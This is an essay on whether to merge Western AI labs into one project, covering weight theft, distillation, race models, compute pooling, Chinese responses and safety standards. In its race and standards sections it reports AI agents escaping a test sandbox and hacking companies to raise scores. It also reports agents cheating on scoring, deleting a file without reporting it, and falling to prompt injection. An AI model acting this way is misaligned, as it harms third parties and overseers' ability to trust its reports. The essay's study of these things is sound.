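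This makes it urgent to stop small groups, but it gives little support to the case for a merger. SL3 is the security level meant to stop criminals and insiders. The labs are already close to it and can reach it separately, without government clearances or isolated networks. Small groups would also gain little from stealing a model while free open models are nearly as capable, unless the stolen model could do something much more dangerous.

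State help matters most against China. A merger might help the labs reach SL5 sooner, but it might also lead China to attack sooner, so it could make theft less likely or more likely. A merger proposal that rests on keeping weights from China therefore needs a dated plan for reaching SL4 and SL5, with an estimate of how much longer three separate labs would take.

### Why a merger wouldn't stop distillation

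Distillation can be done without a break-in because it requires only a model's answers. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of doing it on a huge scale. The agencies say that since at least late 2024 these companies have sent millions of requests to versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok and collected billions of *tokens*, the fragments of words that models read and write. They consider distillation the core of the companies' development strategy and think the Chinese government probably knew.

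The companies get access as customers, buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among developers. They also use cloud providers, resellers that hide who the user is, and gray-market middlemen known as "transfer stations", which get around the American labs' bans on Chinese users. If a lab blocks one path, the companies' software automatically switches to another. They also check the quality of the answers in case the lab is deliberately giving them bad ones.

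All of this would work just as well against a single project that sold access to its models. The merged project could be better at noticing the copying, since the agencies say the Chinese companies spread their requests over several providers so that nobody sees the whole pattern. It would also leave only one American model family to copy, whereas the Chinese companies now try to take the best features of each. But the labs could pool their records of suspicious accounts without merging. And if the project let several companies adapt and sell its models, as some designs do, a distiller would still have several sellers to use.

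The draft SL5 standard lists a model's outputs among the things a lab must protect, because others can use them to train their own models, a practice called distillation. A lab can protect outputs on an isolated network, where no customer sees them. If it sells access to the model, it can limit how much output each customer gets, hide the model's reasoning and check who is buying. Keeping the best models off the open market protects their outputs better but reduces revenue. Anthropic has already done this with Mythos, while it had two close competitors.

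## Would one project end the race among Western labs?

A merger that did nothing for security could still be worthwhile if it let researchers slow down when a model worried them. A lab that delays a model for more testing is the only one set back by the delay, but its rivals benefit just as much from the lower chance of a disaster. So each lab has reason to be less careful than the labs would collectively like. If one lab cuts its testing and the others respond by cutting theirs, the result is a *race to the bottom*.

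### A model of teams that trade safety for speed

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of this problem that later researchers still build on. In the model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

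A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if the winner's AI causes a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the *enmity* between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

The maximum capability, µ, determines how far a team can make up for lower capability by dropping precautions. Dropping all of them adds one point to the team's score. If µ is 1, that point can close any gap in capability, but if µ is 6, it seldom decides the race.

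Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All the teams then choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Now let one team lower its safety by a small amount ε.

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s to the team and a rival's win is worth s(1 − e), so the difference is se and the team gains εse/µ.
- It would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and its AI is now more dangerous by ε, so it loses ε/n.

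Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, which gives s = µ/(en) and a chance of disaster of 1 − µ/(en). If µ is larger than en, they take full precautions. With µ = 1 and full enmity, two teams face a 50 percent chance of disaster and three face 67 percent. A single team gains nothing by cutting safety, so it takes full precautions and there is no disaster. This last result follows almost directly from the assumption that full precautions always work, so it supports a merger less strongly than it appears to.

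The labs do know a good deal about each other, since testing firms publicly rank their models. If every team knows the others' capabilities, only the gap Δ between the top two matters. To overtake a leader with safety s, the runner-up must set its own safety Δ lower, for a payoff of s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its payoff is s(1 − e). The two payoffs are equal when s = Δ/e, and if the leader took more precautions than that, the runner-up would do better by overtaking it. The leader therefore takes almost no precautions when the top two are nearly level. In December 2026 only three index points separated the top three labs, though index points aren't the model's units of capability.

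| Teams (µ = 1) | Nobody knows, e = 1 | Nobody knows, e = 0.5 | Everyone knows, e = 1 | Everyone knows, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0% | 67% | 42% |
| 3 | 67% | 33% | 75% | 53% |
| 5 | 80% | 60% | 83% | 67% |

Extra teams never reduce the risk in either of these cases, but they can when each team knows its own capability and not the others'. Only weak teams then cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. At an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five still raises the risk from 56 to 72 percent when µ = 1, but lowers it from 2.1 to 0.5 percent when µ = 6. So extra labs help only if skill matters much more than recklessness and the labs can't see each other's progress.

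Armstrong and colleagues recommend mergers as the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams. But the table shows that halving the enmity between three labs reduces the risk more than merging them into two. Joint projects are one way to reduce enmity, and the paper also suggests building trust, sharing technology and agreeing on common aims.

### What later models changed

In the 2013 model, each team chooses its safety level once, and the only downside of precautions is lost speed. *To regulate or not* (2019) spreads the race over many rounds, in which precautions reduce a team's payoff as well as its speed. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. More firms again means more speed and more danger. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though they expect AGI to do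 them more harm than good. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a similar situation as a "suicide region".

When the number of firms is below the critical number, giving each firm more resources can reduce the danger, because it can then pursue both speed and safety. This supports having few labs, but not quite having only one.

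Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, are more hopeful about rivals. They model two firms that care only about profit but can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and a disaster can happen only while the best model is ahead of that research. If the risk is low, the firms race. At intermediate risk, they may either race or hold each other back. At high risk, mutual restraint is an equilibrium and racing is not. In this model, fear of disaster can produce some of the restraint that a merger would, if the firms recognize the danger.

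Knowing rivals' capabilities adds to the danger in the 2013 model, whereas secrecy adds to it in Fudenberg and Koh's, because a firm that hides its best AI system can build a larger lead before its rival responds. The results differ because teams in the 2013 model choose once, so they can use information only to decide how reckless to be, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms interact repeatedly and can also use it to catch cheating. Real labs can respond to each other, so Fudenberg and Koh's model is probably closer to the truth here. If so, labs that keep strong systems internal, as Anthropic did with Mythos, make restraint harder.

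There is a little experimental evidence on how people behave in a race. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had about 340 people play a race in pairs. A safe move advanced a player one step and an unsafe move one and a half, but unsafe moves raised the player's own risk of a setback on winning. They expected people to be more careful when the maximum risk was higher, but found no significant difference between maximums of 60 and 90 percent. People were more likely to play unsafe after their opponent had done so. Players who were behind also took more risks, though that result was weaker. These two findings were exploratory, and the players risked only their own winnings, so they show at most that people copy a rival's recklessness when the stakes are small.

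### How the labs behaved in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic is the best-documented case of a lab weakening a safety promise because of its rivals' conduct. Its old policy required it to pause or delay training if a model's abilities outpaced its safeguards. It dropped that requirement in February 2026, in an update that *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, calls the policy's most significant yet. The company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. One executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reports.

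The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists measures that the company plans to take whatever others do. A second, more ambitious list is for the whole industry, and Anthropic commits to staying in line with it only where it is confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same. It reasons that if a careful lab paused alone, the labs with the weakest protections would set the pace, which is very close to the race model. The policy also notes that the situation "has not yet arisen", so Anthropic weakened its promise in anticipation of a race to the bottom.

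In its February announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave two reasons besides competition: it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one of its danger thresholds, and no company could reach the highest security level alone. A single project would have just as much trouble with the thresholds.

Staff at the labs describe the pressure more bluntly. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 over what he saw as a race with OpenAI, and wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote the same week that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at full speed for much longer. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes him hoping for voluntary slowdowns "until shared safety bars are established".

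In July, employees of competing labs asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a deliberate slowdown. Their statement, Pacing the Frontier, describes intense competitive pressure on each company. Willison counts 1,324 signatures. According to Fortune (2026), the signers include Pachocki, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, Meta's chief scientist and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety.

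Statements like these are easy to make, and companies can have other motives for them, since rules may protect established firms from newcomers. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, pointed out that OpenAI had worked to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits. Coxon's resignation is better evidence because it meant giving up his job.

Evidence of shortened testing is weaker. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that competition is driving a race to the bottom. It cites a July 2024 *Washington Post* report, in which OpenAI employees said the company had "failed" a first test on safety, and a May 2025 CNBC report that AI companies were putting products before safety. Ordinary pressure to sell could explain what both reports describe, and a merged project with private investors would face it too.

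Release dates are also weak evidence of a race. Google made four releases in seven weeks, but training takes months, so the dates alone don't show that Google cut a test to beat a competitor.

OpenAI's conduct in July doesn't fit the race model well. Its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a security test. Sam Altman said the breach forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). So a lab in a close race can stop training on its own, at least for a while after a public failure.

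### When labs copy each other's safety work

Competition can also improve safety. In a *race to the top*, labs adopt a rival's precautions because they don't want to look less responsible, or because customers and governments come to expect them. Forethought adds that rivals have reason to examine each other's systems and publish safety research.

The best example is again Anthropic's policy, first published in September 2023. By Anthropic's account, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, and some companies later built filters like Anthropic's against bioweapons requests. California, New York and the European Union then began to require such frameworks by law. Anthropic is judging its own influence, and the other labs might have done the same without it. But the order of events is consistent with its account, and a single merged lab in 2023 would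 have had no other lab's policy to copy.

The practices that spread didn't require a lab to slow down much. A framework is a document, and Anthropic says it could put its filters and related safeguards in place at reasonable cost. The promise to pause could have slowed Anthropic far more, and Anthropic gave it up. On this evidence, races to the top are good at spreading precautions that barely slow labs down, but bad at gaining time, which a merger is supposed to provide.

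### The urn and the one good lab

A critic of Forethought's article argued that more labs would be dangerous even if they didn't race. The critic compared building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn that holds both safe and disastrous systems. The critic thinks attack is easier than defense, so one disastrous system would do more harm than a safe one could prevent. On this view, it would be best to build AGIs rarely, inspect each one, and use any safe one to improve the odds before building another.

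If each draw had an independent 5 percent chance of disaster, three draws would carry a 14 percent risk and five draws 23 percent. But the number of draws depends on how many new systems people build, which wouldn't necessarily fall if there were fewer labs. A single project that trained three models in a year would draw as often as three labs that trained one each. The draws probably aren't independent either. The labs train their models in similar ways, and if the shared method produces dangerous systems, it will do so however many labs use it.

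Tom Davidson, one of the article's authors, replied that a single responsible lab could change what all the others do. He gave three ways:

- It could find a method of making very capable AI safe, and share it.
- It could produce convincing evidence that ordinary training leads AI to seek power.
- It could develop safety practices that a company can afford.

The critic gave the first a 75 percent chance of meaningfully changing the risk if it happened, the second 30 percent and the third 20 percent. But the critic doubted that companies would hand valuable secrets to competitors, and saw no sign of a race to the top so far.

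Davidson also compared five labs, two of which have solved the safety problem, with one lab that has a 40 percent chance of solving it. He prefers the five, because with one lab there's a 60 percent chance that nobody has a solution. But the three labs without a solution might still build something dangerous, so the choice depends on whether safe AI can protect people from dangerous AI. Davidson thinks it can for the next few years, but he thinks dangerous AI might gain the advantage once AI can design weapons that could end the world.

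Events since then have partly supported both sides. In 2025 the critic noted that companies had released models that plainly lied to users, and that people, including the critic, used them anyway because they were so capable. Davidson agreed that this weakened the case for races to the top, though he doubted that an ordinary government project would do much better. He had also become more worried about racing, and thought two projects were probably better than six, though still probably better than one.

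Events in the summer of 2026 fit Davidson's second point better. OpenAI disclosed its agents' break-ins on July 21, and a week later more than 1,200 employees of rival labs had signed the Pacing the Frontier statement. Evidence from one lab seems to have changed opinions at the others quickly, although there is no sign yet that it changed how fast they train models.

### What a merger would leave in place

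Merging the labs wouldn't remove every reason to hurry. Forethought expects some racing between teams inside a single project. Former OpenAI and Anthropic researchers might each want their own design for the next big training run, and the team with the best early results would have a good case for getting the chips. This should still be milder than a race between companies, because the teams would share an employer and one director could stop them both.

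Political pressure could get worse. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026 that "we can't pause" because China won't, according to Axios. Today he would have to persuade several companies of that, but in a government project he or a colleague might set the schedule. Announcing a delay would be especially hard if Washington had created the project to beat China. There would be financial pressure too, since Axios reports that about 40 percent of the stock market now depends on expectations about AI.

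Unless the government banned frontier training outside the project, Amazon or another company close behind could soon take a merged lab's place in the race. Researchers who disliked the merger could also leave to start their own companies, just as Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI and founded Safe Superintelligence. Even with a ban on domestic labs, foreign developers could still train models and publish the weights.

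The transition to a single project might even speed up the race. If the labs expected to merge in two years, each would want to have the best model by then, because that would improve its terms in the merger and its staff's positions in the merged project. A merger plan therefore needs a limit on training during the negotiations.

### How much racing would remain under good rules

The alternative to a single project is several labs under government rules, so the race is a reason to merge them only to the extent that it would continue under good rules.

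Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, gives illustrative numbers for this comparison. His model covers the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. He assumes that three labs racing at full speed would get through this period in 18 months with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, and he sets the strength of competition so that they choose that speed. The results therefore show how much different limits would matter if real labs raced this hard, not whether they do.

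| Arrangement in Gan's model | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Four or five labs racing | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three labs racing | 18 months | 75% |
| Two labs racing | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three labs, one of which slows down alone | Varies by lab | 57% |
| Common speed rule, at most 12 months' delay | 30 months | 47% |
| Common speed rule, no deadline | 69 months | 6% |

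Under the common rule, the labs choose the pace that is best for them jointly. Gan's formula gives the same pace when the number of labs is set to one, because a single owner also bears all the risk to the labs' business and has no rivals. So in this model, a merger slows development no more than a perfectly enforced speed rule would.

A merger has an advantage when rules are missing, weak or badly enforced. The White House Accord requires safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed, so Gan expects the race to continue as fast as before. In the model, even a law that made three labs spend 25 percent of their compute on safety would leave a 54 percent chance of catastrophe, because the labs would also put more into capability research. With a common speed rule and the same safety spending, the chance falls to 4 percent. A merger could therefore reduce the risk by at most 50 percentage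 points compared with the spending law alone, and only if the project were free to take its time.

A merged project probably wouldn't follow the 69-month path. That path requires cutting capability research from 50 percent of compute to 0.06 percent, which is close to a pause lasting almost six years, and Gan's model has no foreign rival. If the project's political leaders would accept only a year's delay, the risk is 47 percent at the usual level of safety spending, the same as for three labs under a rule with that deadline. The absolute figures also depend on the assumed danger. If the risk at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, a common rule lowers it to about 4 percent, so there is much less to gain from either a merger or a rule.

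Anyone proposing a merger to end the race should say how long the project could delay a training run, who could overrule that delay, and why the government couldn't impose the same delay on three labs.

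## Would pooling compute lengthen the lead over China?

Some supporters of a merger want the West to speed up now so that it can slow down later. If China is eight months behind, a project that stops for ten months to study a worrying model falls into second place. If China is 18 months behind, the project could take the same pause and still be eight months ahead. Forethought points out that a faster American effort could therefore mean less racing. The extra time would matter most between human-level AI and superintelligence, when Forethought thinks safety work is particularly valuable.

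The extra speed would come from combining the labs' chips. The best-known estimate covers both the speedup from pooling those chips and the speedup a rich government could buy, which are separate questions.

### Epoch AI's estimate for a national project

In July 2025, Berg and Ho estimated how large a training run the United States could carry out by the end of 2027. They assumed the government would start a project, bring private compute into it, and spend the same share of GDP as the Apollo program did at its peak.

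1. **Money.** Apollo's peak share was about 0.8 percent of GDP, or $244 billion a year today. (The Manhattan Project's was half that.)
2. **Chips.** The project spends 80 percent of the money on hardware for three years, and each dollar buys 30 percent more computing every year. Running for 100 days at 40 percent of their rated speed, the chips perform about 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations.
3. **A second route.** Projecting Nvidia's sales to American companies gives the equivalent of 27 million H100 chips, and a run of about 3 × 10²⁹ operations.
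4. **Power.** Those chips need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City's average of 5.7. The industry already planned 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity for 2027. The government could put the project first in line under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private production for national defense.

The headline figure, 2 × 10²⁹ operations, lies between the two results. A training run of that size would be about 500 times as large as Grok 3's and would happen about two years ahead of the trend.

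Pooling accounts for only about half of that gain. In a footnote, Berg and Ho estimate that consolidation alone would give the largest project four to five times as much compute. Frontier training runs were growing at roughly that rate each year, so pooling would add about a year to the lead. The other year comes from new money, which Congress could spend on three labs without merging them.

Berg and Ho acknowledge that a much larger training run could be delayed, because it needs experiments and trial runs that must happen one after another. This is partly why GPT-4.5 took longer than expected. They also warn that if a war over Taiwan prompted the project, the war might cut off the supply of chips.

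### What pooling would buy now

Private investment in AI has since surpassed Apollo-scale spending. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts worldwide investment in AI chips and data centers at close to $1 trillion a year, equal to about 3 percent of US GDP. Apollo-scale spending would add only a quarter to that. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia alone will ship the equivalent of 23 million H100s in 2026, almost as many as Berg and Ho projected for the whole national project by the end of 2027. Because chips are already scarce, much of the new public money might just raise their price.

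Pooling compute also looks less useful than it once did. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.74 million H100s (plausible range 1.25 to 2.19 million), according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Anthropic had somewhat more than a million and xAI had 600,000 to 700,000. Google had about four million in operation, but DeepMind probably used slightly under half. Meta's frontier lab had perhaps a million.

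On those figures, the three leading labs together had about 2.5 times the compute of the largest one, and all five had about 3.4 times. If a leading lab's compute grows by a factor of g each year, multiplying it by m gives a gain of 12 × log m ÷ log g months. OpenAI's compute has been growing about fourfold a year. The total computing power of AI chips sold has grown only about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, and the labs will have to slow toward that rate once they run out of other companies' chips to rent.

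| What the project pools | Multiple of the largest lab's compute | Gain if labs grow 4× a year | Gain if labs grow 2.5× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three leading labs | 2.5 | 8 months | 12 months |
| Five labs with the most compute | 3.4 | 11 months | 16 months |
| Berg and Ho's estimate | 4 to 5 | 12 to 14 months | 18 to 21 months |

These are months of compute growth, and models also improve through better research methods, so the gain in capability could be smaller. Sharing the labs' research secrets would offset some of this. The jump also happens only once, and after it the project grows no faster than the supply of chips allows.

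Labs are already pooling some compute through the market. Anthropic has agreed to rent xAI's whole Colossus 1 data center, which has the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s. OpenAI and Anthropic are also growing faster than the industry. If two labs of equal size eventually held most of the chips, merging them would only double the leader's compute, which equals six months of growth if compute grows fourfold a year.

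A government could get a much larger multiple by taking chips from cloud customers and advertising systems. Five American companies own 71 percent of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI. But taking those chips would be requisition, which doesn't require a merger, because Washington could give them to several labs.

If security rules out links between distant sites, a merged project may also be unable to train one model on all its chips. Even without a merger, the capacity of the largest single data center has doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI.

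### The change in the lead as a sum

The lead after a merger equals the present lead plus the months gained by pooling compute, minus the months lost to integration and the months China gains by speeding up or stealing. The values below are invented, except for the starting lead of eight months and the pooling gains, which follow from the calculation above.

| Months | Favorable case | Unfavorable case |
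|---|---|---|
| Present lead | 8 | 8 |
| Gained by pooling | +11 | +6 |
| Lost to integration | −3 | −9 |
| China speeds up or steals | −2 | −5 |
| Lead after the merger | 14 | 0 |

In the favorable case, five labs combine quickly and China can do little about it. In the unfavorable one, two labs already hold most of the chips, the staff spend most of a year reorganizing, and China responds forcefully. Because the losses from integration come before the gains, even a merger that ends well could shorten the lead for a while, which would be a serious problem if AGI arrived during that time.

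Theft is hard to represent in the sum because it can remove a whole lead at once. A 25 percent chance of losing a 14-month lead is an average loss of 3.5 months, but the project would lose either all 14 months or none.

The starting lead of eight months is also open to dispute. In July the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* put China six to eight months behind. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which covers progress in 2025, describes the gap between the top American and Chinese models as almost completely closed. The state newspaper article *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the performance gap at about 3 percent. When a test has become easy for every leading model, scores can be close even if one model is several months behind, so eight months remains a reasonable starting point. If the true lead were two months, the favorable merger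 would still add six months, but the unfavorable one would put China ahead.

### Whether China has the chips to respond

The best reply to fears of a Chinese sprint is that China lacks the chips for one. Huawei, its leading chip designer, will produce the equivalent of about 880,000 H100s in 2026, less than 4 percent of Nvidia's output, according to Epoch AI. The main shortage is of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that supplies an AI chip with data. With only Chinese-made memory, Huawei's output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's entire usable supply of this memory in 2028, its output would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's. A decree from Beijing wouldn't end the shortage quickly. Forethought, which leans against a merger, lists China's lack of compute as one reason its conclusion could be wrong.

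But China has more compute than Huawei's output suggests. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reports two separate estimates of about 2.7 and 2.8 million H100-equivalents. The first is a count of chips, including smuggled ones and those used through foreign cloud services, and the second is inferred from what Chinese companies need. Both totals exceed what any one American lab used at the end of 2025, but China's compute is spread over many companies. If the best-supplied Chinese lab has a fifth of it, a Chinese merger would multiply that lab's compute by five, twice the multiple that the three leading Western labs would get from merging.

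China could therefore still pool the compute it has, even though its chip shortage limits how much it can build. In practice, pooling would give it well short of a fivefold gain, because its chips are of different makes and many are abroad, where American rules can apply to them.

Those rules may affect the lead more than a merger would. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029. An H200 counts as one H100-equivalent, so the sale would more than double ChinaTalk's total. If an administration merged the labs and approved such a sale, the lead could easily end up shorter than before.

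### Sabotage and retaliation

China could also respond by slowing the West down. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a US Manhattan Project for superintelligence would invite attack. It describes a desert compound, visible to satellites and staffed by top researchers, many of them Chinese nationals. Beijing has reason to stop such a project because its success would put China at America's mercy, and losing control of the AI might destroy China along with everyone else.

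Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe a series of escalating responses that starts with espionage. The next step is covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers damage training data or weights so that the finished model performs poorly. The victim might not notice, because training is unpredictable anyway. Open cyberattacks on cooling and power would follow, then missile strikes on data centers, and finally a wider conflict. Burying the data centers would make construction take three to five times as long, and saboteurs could strike before the work was finished. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the resulting standoff *mutual assured AI malfunction*, by analogy with nuclear deterrence, and expect it to restrain both countries.

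Three separate labs close to superintelligence would also frighten China, so the argument doesn't apply only to a merger. But a merger under government direction would make the aim look official. One successful attack on the merged project could also halt all Western frontier AI development, whereas an attack on Anthropic today would leave OpenAI and Google running.

Better security could make the standoff more dangerous. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) explains that the standoff stays stable only while rivals can see and interfere with each other's projects. To keep the standoff stable, security has to keep out terrorists but let in foreign spies, which is roughly the opposite of SL5's purpose. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that if hacking and covert sabotage stopped working, only the threat of missiles would remain. A state might then fire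 on a data center because it wrongly believed that a dangerous model was being trained there.

There are good reasons to doubt that China would escalate far. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that cyberattacks have rarely done severe, well-targeted damage, even in wars between capable states. Firing missiles at American soil would risk nuclear war. Forethought suggests China could blockade Taiwan instead, but China is 2.7 times as exposed to chip supply shocks as the United States, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Quiet sabotage seems the most likely response, and it would cause months of delay that nobody could attribute with confidence.

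### Whether racing makes the rival race

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that racing is against a country's own interests. Supporters of racing see a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this overestimates the benefits of racing in two cases. If both countries race, each faces more danger from AI takeover, misuse and preventive war. If only one races, it may never become dominant, because the other can steal or sabotage its models.

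| One country's choice | Payoff if the rival holds back | Payoff if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race, as supporters see it | 4 | 2 |
| Race, after the revision | 3 | 1 |

Even with the revised numbers, racing is never the worse choice for the United States if China's decision is fixed. The argument for restraint therefore depends on influencing that decision. Suppose China races with probability q if the United States races, and with probability p if the United States holds back. Racing is then worth 3 − 2q and holding back is worth 3 − 3p, so restraint pays when p is less than two-thirds of q. If an American race made a Chinese one certain, restraint would have to cut the chance of a Chinese race below two-thirds. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum rely only on the order of the payoffs, not their exact values, so this threshold only illustrates what one has to believe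 for restraint to pay.

They do think American restraint would have a large effect, because in 2025 they saw little sign that China was racing to AGI. They cite a study by Ó hÉigeartaigh that found no support for the claim that China was racing, either in its public rhetoric or in the evidence on its investment. If they are right, a merger meant to beat China to AGI could prompt China to start racing. They define racing by motive, so a merger meant only to improve security might not count, but Beijing would have to guess the motive.

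### How Beijing reads American moves

China had not merged its own labs by mid-2026. The Cairo Review describes China's policy as "state steering". State-owned companies build large computing centers, agencies buy and lease compute, and the government sets standards, while the labs stay formally independent. A state takeover could drive away the researchers and entrepreneurs who make the labs useful.

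According to the Cairo Review, perhaps the most important of several events that could push Beijing further would be evidence that American or allied labs had crossed a dangerous threshold while China still depended on private companies with other priorities. An announced Western merger could easily look like such evidence. Even then, Beijing would probably begin with tighter licensing and control over who gets compute. It could therefore pool chips by administrative order while Western lawyers were still negotiating, which is a reason to take the unfavorable case seriously.

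Beijing already suspects that the American labs work for the state. Chinese analysts point to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and to the Anthropic engineers working inside the National Security Agency. Many American analysts assume the same about Chinese labs, although The Cairo Review finds no evidence that those labs are deeply involved in military work. A merger would confirm Beijing's suspicion, which would probably strengthen the Chinese officials who want to move faster. It might instead provoke a milder reaction because Beijing would be less surprised, but this is less likely.

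### Whether the project would use its lead to pause

Even the favorable merger doesn't create extra time before China reaches a dangerous level of AI. That date depends on China's own progress, and in this case it comes two months sooner. The West gains 11 months and loses three, so it reaches that level eight months earlier. Researchers then have eight months less to prepare and must pause for eight months to recover that time. After the pause, the West's lead is six months, two fewer than without the merger.

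The exchange can still be worthwhile, because safety researchers may learn more from a month with a human-level system than from a month preparing for it, and the system could help with the work. But they are certain to lose the early months, and they gain the later ones only if the project stops. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that tests for dangerous abilities lose much of their value when nobody can act on a bad result.

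Pressure to beat China would make a pause hard to announce and could lead political leaders to accept more danger. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recall that the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere with the first atomic bomb at three in a million. They fear that officials in an AI race would accept a risk above 10 percent rather than fall behind. The director of a merged project couldn't easily reassure those officials, because no one outside China knows what its labs have yet to release. A cautious defense secretary might treat a measured lead of 14 months as only six, and the pause would then seem to use up all of it.

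## One safety standard or several independent checks

A project with time to pause still has to notice that a model is unsafe. Supporters of a merger think one organization would be better at this because every frontier model would have to meet the same standard. At present, the least careful lab decides for itself how much to test, and everyone else shares the risk. A single standard would raise that lab to the level of the most careful one. Opponents answer that labs find each other's mistakes, and that a merged lab would have no comparable lab to check its work.

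### How much the labs differ today

Gray Swan, a security startup, began publishing its own safety tests of AI models in December 2026. One test measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, by fooling the scoring system or crossing a boundary they should respect. Each agent faces 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and every variant is run five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one case, an agent assigned to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

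Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 20 models in this test, and nine of them show the range.

| Developer | Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
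| xAI | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

These differences matter beyond the test. According to Faisal, Anthropic researchers found in August that models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways. A common standard that could bring every model down to a rate of one or two percent would be a real gain.

But the table doesn't show that a merger would do this. Google's models range from 8.0 to 62.8 percent, which is nearly as wide as the range across all 20 models. Claude Opus 5 cheated more than three times as often as Opus 5.5. Having one owner doesn't make models equally safe. Part of the spread probably reflects the age and size of the models, but a merged project would have old and small models too.

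A standard would have to set a limit on test results, whoever owned the models. Every Google model in the table would fail a 5 percent limit, for example. That limit would also be hard to apply to models close to it, such as Opus 5.5, whose plausible range runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. Gray Swan pays for these tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers, so a regulator would want a second tester.

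The most careful lab also varies by hazard. In *prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as a web page. Google's Gemini 4 Argon resisted this best in testing, with a 2.3 percent chance that an attack would succeed within 15 attempts, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) ("OpenAI and Anthropic AI agents cheat far less than competitors"). For Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the chance was 64.7 percent. A good rulebook would therefore combine OpenAI's approach to cheating with Google's approach to prompt injection, and a government could legally require separate companies to follow it.

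Rivals also show what is possible. Because one developer has reached 0.8 percent, nobody can claim that a rate of 50 percent is unavoidable. A regulator overseeing a single developer could judge it only by its older models and its own claims.

### When the rule itself is wrong

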